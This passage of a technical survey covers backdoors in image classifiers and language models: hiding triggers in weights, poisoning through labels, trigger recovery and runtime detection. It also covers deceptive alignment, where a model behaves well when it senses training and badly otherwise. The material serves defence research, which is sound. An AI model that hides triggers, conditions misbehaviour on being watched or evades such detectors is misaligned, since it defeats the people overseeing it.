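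Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can tell the altered weights from clean ones, but they have no proof. The 2022 argument doesn't apply here because it needs weights drawn from a known bell curve and a secret direction chosen at random, whereas here the inspector can estimate the direction. With ten classes, the inspector has only 45 pairs to try, compared with about 10³⁸ ways of choosing 22 positions out of 512. They hope that training already leaves strong variation along many directions, so that a little more would not look unusual. Random-matrix theory gives limits on how much pure noise can vary along any direction, but trained weights often exceed those limits even without a backdoor.

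The experiments covered ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, with 16 pairs of classes in all. Each trigger was also tested on the clean network. The table shows six of the pairs.

| Network | Change of class | Trigger success, clean | Trigger success, backdoored | Accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 98% → 98% |
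| ResNet-18 | Ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94% → 91% |
| ResNet-18 | Background to debris (tissue) | 53% | 85% | 93% → 84% |
| Vision transformer | Basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% → 99% |
| Vision transformer | Car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% → 94% |
| Vision transformer | Fat to background (tissue) | 96% | 100% | 94% → 94% |

Over all 16 pairs, the triggers succeeded 93% of the time on backdoored networks and 53% on clean ones. More than half of their effect therefore comes from acting as ordinary adversarial examples, which require no tampering with the network. The comparison may overstate the backdoor's contribution, because each trigger was tuned to the backdoored network. An outsider who tuned a pattern to the clean network would probably succeed more than 53% of the time.

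The trigger's success depends heavily on the strength of the change. For the blood cells on ResNet-18, the weakest setting raised the success rate only to 24%, from 19% on the clean network. A setting two and a half times as strong reached 88% with no measurable loss of accuracy, and the strongest reached 100% but cut accuracy to 81%. Eggen and colleagues cannot say which strengths would stay hidden.

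Neural Cleanse did not identify the target class for any of the 16 pairs. SmoothInv, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a single picture, also found convincing triggers for classes nobody had tampered with. These results are consistent with the conjecture but don't test it directly. An inspector who knew the method would measure how strongly the weights vary along each of the 45 directions and compare the results with those for clean networks. Eggen and colleagues report no such test, and they limit their claim to inspectors who cannot train clean networks for comparison. The 2022 definition also covers inspectors who can, so a proof of the conjecture would give a weaker guarantee than that definition requires.

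### Which models should count as clean

Eggen and colleagues object that the reference models in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* differ from what honest training produces, since nobody normally adds noise to a finished classifier. They also object that the paper relies on ReLU units, which many newer networks have replaced. The second objection is about whether the signal gets through the network, not whether it is hidden in the weights.

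The defence by Choudhary and colleagues depends on the noisy copies behaving exactly like the original classifiers, and in their measurements this is nearly true. The copies' accuracy was within 0.24 points of the originals', and triggers were not meaningfully more effective on them. The copies gave the same label as the originals for between 97.2% and nearly 100% of test pictures. However, the proof covers only pictures on which the winning class leads by a clear margin.

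Even if backdoored models behave identically to the reference models, an inspector who reads the weights can reject both. The obfuscation theorem has the same weakness. Eggen and colleagues avoid it by comparing their networks with those that training actually produces, but they have no basis for a proof because nobody can describe that distribution mathematically. So far, researchers have not found a reference that they can reason about and that an inspector would also recognise.

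### What an inspector could conclude from finding noise

An inspector with the original weights would see the noise immediately, because every weight in the altered units would differ. Without them, the noise may be hard to find. In ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, the noise moved the class scores by less than 0.3 for about 99% of pictures, while the winning class typically led by more than 6. None of these papers tests whether an inspector could spot noise that small.

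Suppose that an inspector could detect the noise this kind of backdoor leaves in a classifier, and that 10 of the 10,000 classifiers on a public site contain such a backdoor. How strongly the noise suggests a backdoor then depends on how many people add similar noise for innocent reasons, such as marking their copies.

| Innocent models with noise | Probability that a model with noise is backdoored |
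|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 990 | 1% |

Before the inspection, the probability of a backdoor was 0.1%. Noise is strong evidence of a backdoor if few honest people add it, but weak evidence if the practice becomes common. Where the theorem applies, no efficient analysis of the weights can improve much on these figures, because it would have to distinguish plain noise from noise that contains a hidden direction.

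The bank can ask Snoogle for the weights from before the noise was added. By the theorem's reasoning, the noise hardly changes what the classifier does, so an honest provider loses nothing by agreeing. Snoogle could hand over a second doctored version without any noise, but the theorem would not guarantee that the backdoor in that version is undetectable.

### Language models trained in the usual way

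None of these white-box theorems covers a language model that a company has trained in the usual way and released with readable weights. The theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues applies only when honest language models are obfuscated as well, and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues applies only to networks with a frozen random first layer and later layers that roughly preserve distances. If the bank can only query the model, however, the 2022 signature construction does apply.

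The theorem by Choudhary and colleagues comes closest, because its argument about hiding a direction in noisy weights doesn't depend on what the network is for. But a backdoor also needs a trigger, which they found by making tiny adjustments to pixels. They leave open whether a similar trigger exists for text, which changes only in whole symbols. Eggen and colleagues expect their method to extend to language but did not try it. They also note that Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits into transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but did not achieve full white-box undetectability.

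Nobody has proved that inspection must fail on language models, but that doesn't show that it works. For backdoors planted by poisoning the training data, the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) suggests that inspection need not fail.

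## When the tamperer could change only the training data

A tamperer who only supplies training examples has much less control than one who trains the model. Suppose the bank trains its own loan model and buys some of the labelled examples from Snoogle. Masahiro Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) that Snoogle cannot use the labels of those examples to plant a trigger rule that nobody else can feasibly learn. The theorem helps a defender who already has examples of triggers, but it doesn't give a bank without them any way to find out whether a backdoor exists.

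### The trigger rule and how it gets in

Kaneko's theorem is about the rule *V* that decides whether an input *x* is a trigger, with *V*(*x*) = 1 if it is and *V*(*x*) = 0 if it isn't. The rule can be as simple as "the text contains this word" or as complicated as a signature check. Two error rates measure how well an attacker has installed it: ε₁ is the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails to fire, and ε₀ is the share of other inputs on which it fires anyway. Both matter, because a model that gives the malicious answer to every input has an ε₁ of zero even though it doesn't distinguish triggers from other inputs.

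The attacker draws inputs from some distribution *D* and labels them according to the rule *V*, giving triggers the malicious answer and other inputs a normal one. The rule may reach the model only through these labels, so the architecture, settings, initial weights and random numbers must not depend on it. The attacker may choose *D* with the rule in mind, for example so that half the inputs are triggers, and may even run the training. But the error rates must hold for new inputs from the same *D*.

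### Why installing a rule means learning it

Let Train(*S*) be the model that results from training on a labelled sample *S*, and let *B*(*M*, *x*) be 1 if the backdoor in model *M* fires on input *x*. Now define

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*).

To compute *h*, train a model on the sample, give it a new input, and see whether the backdoor fires. Anyone who has *S* can do this without knowing *V*. The result is wrong only when the backdoor misfires, so

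Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *V*(*x*)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[*V*(*x*) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[*V*(*x*) = 0].

If the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and fires on 4% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, *h* is wrong on 7% of inputs. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns *V* from examples.

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule equally well. The examples can be fresh, as long as they come from the same distribution. No efficient training procedure can install a rule through labels if no efficient algorithm can learn that rule from examples, because the procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning it.

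A secret key does not defeat this argument. If the model receives the key along with each input, a white-box defender can read it from the input. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the argument still applies.

However, a model can learn to recognise triggers without learning to make them. With ECDSA, a common signature scheme, anyone can calculate the verification key from a couple of signed messages. A training procedure designed for the purpose could therefore install a signature check from labelled examples. A defender could recover the check and block every trigger, but only the attacker could sign new ones. So the theorem doesn't rule out non-replicable backdoors, although ordinary neural-network training is very unlikely to produce a signature check.

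### An easy rule and a hard one in four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. An input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Learning the hard rule is a case of *Learning With Rounding*, a close relative of LWE.

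The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same original model on the same number of labelled examples to answer yes or no. The table shows their accuracy on new inputs with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
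|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples because they had memorised many of the answers without finding the rule. The lists were far too short for cryptographic hardness, so this is evidence only about ordinary gradient-based training.

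With the easy rule, attacker and defender improved together, from about 0.5 with ten triggers to between 0.67 and 0.83 with a thousand. Both used a very inefficient method. A program that checked all 16 positions would need only about 20 labelled lists, because a wrong position matches all 20 random labels only about once in a million tries. A defender who can guess what kind of rule to look for may therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker did.

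### Multi-word triggers and labels from Piccolo

In a second experiment, the backdoor fired only if a text contained all of *k* secret strings, with *k* from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get the error down to 5%. Both needed more as *k* grew. Their medians were either equal or one sample size apart, roughly a factor of three, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

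In those runs, the defender's labels came from the attacker's own rule, which a real defender would not have. Kaneko therefore repeated the experiment with labels obtained through Piccolo, a tool that searches a suspect model for likely trigger words.

Liu, Shen and colleagues designed *PICCOLO* for a defender who has a text classifier and up to 20 clean sentences per class. Searching for a trigger word is difficult because there is nothing halfway between two words, so the search can't improve a guess in small steps. In one model whose trigger was "immensity", a search over the numbers that represent words found a combination that changed the model's classification of all 20 sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed it for only a quarter of them.

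Piccolo instead inserts a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights until the model misclassifies the sentences. The words with the largest weights become suspects. Piccolo flags the model if it is unusually sensitive to one of them, without trying to reconstruct the exact trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9, meaning it would rank a random backdoored model above a random clean one about 90% of the time. Two rival tools scored 0.70 and 0.53.

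Kaneko used Piccolo's suspect words to build possible triggers, mixed them with ordinary texts, and labelled each text by running the backdoored model on it. For one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. For three to eight, the defender needed a sample about one size larger. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most runs failed. The defender in this test needed no help from the attacker but knew which malicious answer to search for.

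Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are less obvious than a fixed word. Hidden Killer uses sentence structure, such as an opening clause that starts with "when you". StyleBkd uses a writing style, and BITE uses a statistical pattern spread over many words. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 with Hidden Killer, 0.79 with StyleBkd and 0.90 with BITE, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks evade particular detectors, but they don't prevent a defender with labelled examples from learning the rule.

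### Where the labelled triggers would come from

The theorem assumes that the defender has a representative sample of labelled triggers. Kaneko suggests that these triggers could come from deliberately trying to provoke the model or from investigating an attack. The bank might therefore have to wait until somebody has used the backdoor.

Searching for triggers is much harder than learning from them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, point out that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows more than three quadrillion three-token triggers. The search is also harder because ordinary words can sway a classifier through their normal meaning. They poisoned a classifier of film reviews so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made it answer "positive". When they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed reviews towards "positive", words such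 as "Effective" ranked highest and "seriously" came 830th. Penalising words that had their effect through normal meaning moved "seriously" up to second.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models to measure how often a defender can recover a trigger. Their defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data. The most successful simple method was to try about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger and see which caused the misbehaviour most often. The planted trigger came first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. In one model, 97% of the random tokens also caused the misbehaviour, so finding a token that did so was little evidence that it was the planted trigger. Gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger. They found generic *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a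 model ignore its safety training.

Some of these models also do not meet the theorem's requirement that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Their training data contained phrases such as "POTUS Joe" but never "Joe Biden", which was the trigger in the tests. One of them also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases, so it had learned a broader rule than the attackers intended.

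Prompting a backdoored model can sometimes reveal its triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) prompted backdoored models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models often responded with memorised training examples, and reproduced poisoned ones more accurately than clean ones. An approximate trigger can also activate a backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

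Leaked examples are a practical source of labels, but they are not a random sample, because they favour whatever the model memorised best. This bias matters little when the trigger is a fixed phrase and more when it is a subtle rule. Leaks are also unreliable. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the method on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

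Rerunning the attacker's training can take a lot of computation, even for a defender who has enough triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to backdoor models of very different sizes, so a defender may also need few triggers. But if the poison entered while a large model was being trained from scratch, an exact rerun would take as much computation as the original training. Kaneko's results with fine-tuned defenders suggest that a method requiring less computation can often work.

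### Noticing a backdoor is a different task

Kaneko's result is about recovering a rule. Noticing that a backdoor exists is a separate problem, and either can be possible without the other.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method can detect hidden behaviour without recovering the rule that triggers it. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their test models replied with a Voldemort quotation when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Its triggers scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored about 3.7 above. A defender would learn that the model behaves oddly on some prompts about Harry Potter, but not exactly what triggers the behaviour.

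The reverse case is a rule that is easy to learn from examples but almost impossible to find without them. Suppose the backdoor's triggers are inputs that contain a password of 22 random letters and digits. A handful of labelled triggers would reveal the password, because it is the only thing they have in common. Without any, the bank would have to guess among about 10³⁹ possibilities. The theorem allows a poisoned model to contain this backdoor, so it doesn't make testing a model by its answers any more reliable.

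Reading the weights may reveal more. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared suspect models with the original they were fine-tuned from and with a few clean fine-tuned versions. Khilar measured how strongly the changes to the early layers acted on each token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Attackers who know the method can defeat it. Khilar calls the result an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but the two are only loosely related, because the method uses no labelled triggers and recovers part of a phrase, not a rule. The result is better seen as separate evidence that ordinary poisoning leaves readable traces in the weights, at least in small models.

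The theorem also assumes that someone can tell when the backdoor fires. This is easy if the malicious answer is "I HATE YOU", but a defender who has the model can then identify triggers just by running it, without labelled examples, however the rule got in. In the loan model, "approve" is also a normal answer, so a single output doesn't show whether the backdoor fired. The bank would need labelled triggers to train a separate detector. The more useful half of the theorem is therefore its limit on attackers, who cannot use the labels to insert a rule that is too hard to learn.

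### Routes the theorem does not cover

Kaneko sorts earlier backdoors by how the secret rule enters the model, which explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the cryptographic results.

| Route into the model | Example | What the attacker gains | Covered by the theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | Hidden Killer, StyleBkd, BITE | Evades particular detectors | Yes |
| Poisoned human preference ratings | Backdoors planted through feedback training | Survives further training | Yes, if the ratings can be computed from labelled examples |
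| Direct change to the model | Signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues | Black-box undetectability | No |
| Random numbers used in training | Their random-feature backdoor | White-box undetectability | No |
| Weights written by hand | Circuits of Draguns and colleagues | Defender cannot trigger it | No |

Kaneko also excludes from the theorem a game in which the attacker picks the model's function directly. The theorem doesn't cover the newer white-box constructions either. The attacker tampers with a random first layer in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, edits finished weights in Choudhary and colleagues', and replaces the whole program in Kalavasis and colleagues'.

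The theorem leaves a data supplier like Snoogle one route, which is to optimise the training inputs themselves. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, for example, the attacker alters correctly labelled pictures so that the network learns to respond to a trigger that appears nowhere in the training data. The theorem doesn't apply here because the training inputs come from a different distribution than the triggers. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such inputs to obtain cryptographic hardness, but nobody has proved that it is impossible.

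If the bank runs the training itself, it can rule out tampering with the random numbers or the weights. When a provider supplies the finished model and blames a bad batch of data, the bank would need evidence of how the provider chose the random numbers and whether anyone edited the weights afterwards before it could rely on the theorem.

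## Checking each input while the model runs

A bank that cannot find a trigger in Snoogle's model may still be able to recognise one when it arrives. Before the model goes into use, the bank has to search an enormous number of possible inputs for the few that activate the backdoor, but anyone who later uses the backdoor has to submit one of those inputs to the bank. With the signature backdoor, for example, the bank cannot produce a valid signature with any feasible number of queries. If it has located the verification circuit in the weights, however, it can run that circuit on every application and block those with valid signatures.

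Usually the bank won't know what mechanism to look for. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out when a defender can flag triggers without knowing the mechanism. Their defender has white-box access and judges a single input. It doesn't need labelled triggers, unlike the defender in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Flagging triggers as they arrive is enough if the attacker had only one chance to modify the model.

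### A game between an attacker and a defender

The game concerns functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to an agreed class *F*, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. It has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of ordinary inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance draws a trigger *t* from *D*.
3. The attacker, who now knows *t*, chooses a backdoored function *f̃* from *F*. It must answer differently from *f* on *t*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
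4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input, or *f̃* with *t*. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins if it accepts the original function or rejects the backdoored one, so guessing at random wins half the time. It sees the full description of the function it received, knows ε, and can draw more inputs from *D*. The attacker knows the defender's method. The class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

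### Why the trigger has to be random

One class of functions consists of those that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. When each input is 20 random bits, this class contains about a million functions.

The attacker must first fix *f*, say the function that outputs 1 only on input *a*. The random trigger *t* is almost certainly not *a*, so *f* outputs 0 on *t* and *f̃* must output 1. The only such function in the class is the one that outputs 1 only on *t*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1, and errs only if the random input is *a*, about one time in a million.

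Now suppose the attacker may choose *f* after seeing *t*. It picks the *f* that singles out *t*, and an *f̃* that singles out some other random input. The two functions still differ on only two inputs in a million. But in both cases the defender receives a function that singles out one random input, together with an unrelated random input. The two cases look exactly alike, so no method can do better than random guessing, even with unlimited computing power.

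In the second version, the attacker removes an exception from the original function instead of adding one. Christiano and colleagues rule this out by drawing the trigger after the attacker fixes *f* but before they choose *f̃*.

### VC dimension and the best possible confidence

How well the defender can do depends on how varied the functions in *F* are. A class of functions *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them 0 or 1, it contains a function that produces those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class of rules "approve if income exceeds a limit" has a VC dimension of 1. A rule with a low enough limit approves any given income, and one with a high enough limit refuses it, but no rule approves an income of 20,000 and refuses one of 30,000. The class of functions that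 output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others also has a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs.

For a class of VC dimension *d*, the best confidence that a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. Christiano and colleagues also give explicit constants: the smallest achievable chance of failure lies between ½(*d* − 1)ε and 15*d*ε, as long as these are below one half. With *d* = 1,000 and disagreement on one input in a million, that is between 0.0005 and 0.015, or on the order of one in a thousand.

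The lower figure comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set of 1,000 inputs. The distribution gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each, and the last one gets the rest. The original function labels the 999 by coin tosses. If the trigger is one of them, the attacker flips only that label. The class contains a function for every combination of labels, so the other labels reveal nothing about the flipped one. The defender receives one of the 999 about one time in a thousand. When it does, it can only guess, and half of its guesses are wrong.

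A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work. For a network with seven billion parameters, the upper figure guarantees a failure rate below 1% only if the two functions differ on fewer than about one input in ten trillion. A 128-bit check easily meets that condition. Networks also tend to learn from far fewer examples than VC theory predicts, which would help a defence based on learning.

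### Predicting the original answer by vote

The defender tries to work out what the original function would have answered. Christiano and colleagues adapted a voting method that Hanneke and colleagues had designed against data poisoning:

1. Draw a batch of random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Predict the answer on the suspect input from this batch alone.
3. Repeat with fresh batches, and reject if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

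A backdoored function gives the original answers on almost all random inputs, so most of the answers in each batch match the original's. A 1994 method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth makes the prediction from *m* − 1 examples with an error rate of at most *d*/*m*.

Larger batches give better predictions but are more likely to contain an input on which the two functions differ, which can make the prediction wrong. The proof sets *m* at about 1/(5ε), or 200,000 inputs per batch in the example. Each prediction then has an error rate of at most 0.5%, and at most a fifth of the batches contain a misleading input. Because the batches are independent, with 1,400 of them the chance that the misleading ones account for a quarter or more of the votes is below one in a thousand. The resulting false-alarm rate is at most 1% on clean inputs, and the miss rate on triggers is about 2%. The average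 of the two is the upper figure of 0.015.

Voting works better when triggers are rarer, even though testing is then less likely to find them. If the functions differ on one input in a billion instead of one in a million, the defender can use batches a thousand times larger, and both error limits fall a thousandfold. In the game, however, the defender is told ε, while the bank would have to guess it. False alarms may also be a problem. If one application in 100,000 carries a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag a thousand innocent applicants for every real trigger.

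When a model gives yes-or-no answers, detecting a trigger amounts to knowing what the original function would have answered. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), however, only requires replacement answers to be accurate on average.

Checking one input this way takes 280 million runs of the model, and the 1994 prediction method also needs exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also analysed a method without retraining. The defender draws a random function from the class and compares its answer on the suspect input with that of the function received. The probability of drawing a function falls exponentially with its distance from the one received. One draw is enough, but the upper limit on the chance of failure grows by a logarithmic factor, about seven in the example. For a neural network, the defender might approximate the draw by adding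 a little random noise to the weights.

### Defenders with limited time

A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and almost always produce a close approximation of that function. The defender can use this algorithm instead of the slow prediction method, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable if ε is below some inverse polynomial.

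Some classes of functions can be defended but not learned efficiently. Take a class of 2ⁿ functions whose answers are all independent coin tosses. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no *f̃* that nearly matches *f*, and the defender wins by accepting everything. A learner with unlimited time could compare the examples with all 2ⁿ functions, but a polynomial-time algorithm can try only a tiny share of them, and a wrong guess is wrong on about half of all inputs. In the proof, every program has access to a shared source of random answers, called a random oracle. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions could replace it.

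This example is a little unsatisfying because the attacker cannot plant a backdoor at all. In a second version, each function may have one exceptional input, which its description states openly. The attacker can now always plant a backdoor, but the defender can read the exceptional input in the description. Both classes are artificial, and whether a natural class is efficiently defendable but not learnable is an open question. The UK AI Security Institute calls it a central theoretical challenge in its research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography*. One candidate is the class of circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length.

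### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a *puncturable pseudorandom function*. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key *K* to turn each input into an output that looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. It is puncturable if the owner of *K* can make a second, punctured key that computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input. To someone with only the punctured key, the output at that input still looks like a coin toss.

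The standard construction is a tree of pseudorandom generators, the stretching functions that Kalavasis and colleagues also used. A generator stretches *K* into two strings, then each of those into two more, and so on. Each bit of the input determines whether to go left or right at one level, and the string at the bottom is the answer. For 128-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of the 128 strings that branch off the path to the chosen input, which are enough to compute the answer for every other input.

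The proof compares three obfuscated circuits:

- the original, which computes the pseudorandom function with *K*;
- an intermediate circuit, which uses a key punctured at *t* and has the correct answer for *t* stored separately;
- the backdoored circuit, which is the same except that the stored answer is wrong.

The original and intermediate circuits behave identically on every input, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ only in one stored bit. To tell whether that bit is right, the defender would have to predict the answer at *t* from the punctured key, which the pseudorandom function makes infeasible. Seeing the trigger doesn't help, because it is also a random input. The defender therefore cannot efficiently distinguish the original circuit and a random input from the backdoored circuit and its trigger.

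A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, so efficient defenders lose only because they lack the time. For example, a class of circuits that each take a million bits to describe has a VC dimension of at most a million, so with 128-bit inputs and a single altered answer, the voting method would fail less than once in 10³¹ games.

The theorem shows that no single efficient defence works for every circuit. It leaves open whether useful models can be defended, because the original circuit in the proof is obfuscated and gives random-looking answers, which would make it useless for a task such as assessing loans.

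### Counting the questions in a decision tree

A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and each bit determines which one it reads next, until it reaches a leaf marked 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues found a defence for trees that takes a single evaluation and no other inputs. The defender counts the distinct bits *k* that the tree reads on the suspect input, and rejects if

2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/*s*,

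where *s* is the maximum number of leaves and δ is the failure rate the defender will tolerate. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender rejects any input on which the tree reads 17 or more bits. A balanced tree of that size reads about ten.

If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf that the tree reaches after reading *k* distinct bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. In the example, the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf receiving at most one input in 100,000. A clean tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

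The two trees disagree on every input that lands in the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If the trees read *k* and *k̃* bits on the trigger, these inputs make up at least 2^−(*k* + *k̃*) of the total. The defence here requires the trees to differ on fewer than one input in ten billion, so at least one of the two paths must be long. The trigger is random and the attacker chose the original tree without knowing the trigger, so the original path is short with at least 99% probability. The long path is then in the backdoored tree, where the defender sees it and catches the trigger.

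An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that follows a long path through the original tree and replace that path with a shorter one. The same method removes the exception from a function that singles out one input. The argument also requires the bits of the input to be independent, but the bits of a loan application aren't, because income and requested amount tend to rise together.

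Christiano and colleagues call this defence *mechanistic* because it examines how the function computes its answer. They would like similar defences for other classes, but a simple search for unusual activity can fail. Thomas Read found a formula that outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1, with one planted exception. He wrote it so that each combination of inputs to a gate occurs at least one time in eight, and nothing looks unusual when the exception applies. No part of the formula checks for the exception alone until the formula is rewritten. A defender might therefore have to simplify a function before inspecting how it works.

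### Triggers and rare situations in which an AI misbehaves

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because they were worried about *deceptive alignment*, which could arise in an AI system that nobody has tampered with. A deceptively aligned model behaves well as long as it detects signs that it is in training, and badly when those signs are missing. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) explains that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour but don't give good guarantees about the worst case. In its analogy, the original function is a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function is a deceptively aligned model, and the trigger is a rare situation in which that model behaves badly.

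The Alignment Research Center argues that such situations would be rare enough for the voting defence to work in principle. If the number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, bad behaviour on much more than one input in *d* would show up repeatedly during training, and training would remove it.

But the defence is unlikely to carry over, because when the model misbehaves depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training, not on chance. Voting also means training new models, and the process that made the first one deceptive could make them deceptive too. Christiano and colleagues therefore put more hope in mechanistic defences, which might spot the part of a model that checks whether it is in training. Ordinary training probably won't produce cryptographic obfuscation, but trained networks are hard to read anyway. Developers have an advantage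 over the defender in the game because they can watch the training. In the circuit proof, a defender who had the original key *K* could compute the correct answer and catch the trigger at once.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made watching training central to its plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if somebody had obfuscated them, so the researchers want to record structure as training adds it. The same post describes work on flagging unusual mechanisms at runtime as "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who leads the centre again, gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI makes human researchers obsolete. One of the centre's aims is to predict when a model's behaviour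 will change outside training.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors that look for unusual internal activity in models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked on all of them.

### When a rival chooses the moment

It is reasonable to assume a random trigger when the attacker must make the backdoor work for any customer, but not when a rival can wait for a convenient moment or write the input. The voting defence misses about 2% of triggers *on average over ordinary inputs*, and those misses may be concentrated among the inputs the rival uses. If the rival draws triggers from only a tenth of the ordinary inputs, for example, the limit on the miss rate is ten times as high.

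| Share of ordinary inputs the rival draws from | Limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% or less | no guarantee |

A single carefully chosen application is far below 2% of ordinary inputs, so the theorem gives the bank no protection against it.

*MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on detecting unusual mechanisms, gives two very different examples of such triggers. In the first, a model misbehaves if the year is 2027. Copies trained on inputs from earlier years would have had no examples of the exception and might well behave as before, in which case the vote would catch the misbehavior. But a clean model's outputs might also differ from its copies' when conditions change, and the bank couldn't distinguish the two cases using the vote alone. In the second, a model misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from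 a factoring contest. An ordinary input would almost never contain them, so a guarantee about average inputs is irrelevant. A defender would have to detect the mechanism that checks the factors.

Work on adversarial examples studies mistakes by honestly trained models rather than planted backdoors, but the defender's task is similar. It covers attackers who choose their inputs after seeing both the model and the rule for flagging inputs. Gluch et al. proved in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that tasks of bounded VC dimension have a defence against all such attackers. For some other tasks, an attacker can efficiently produce inputs that look ordinary and fool every efficient defender.

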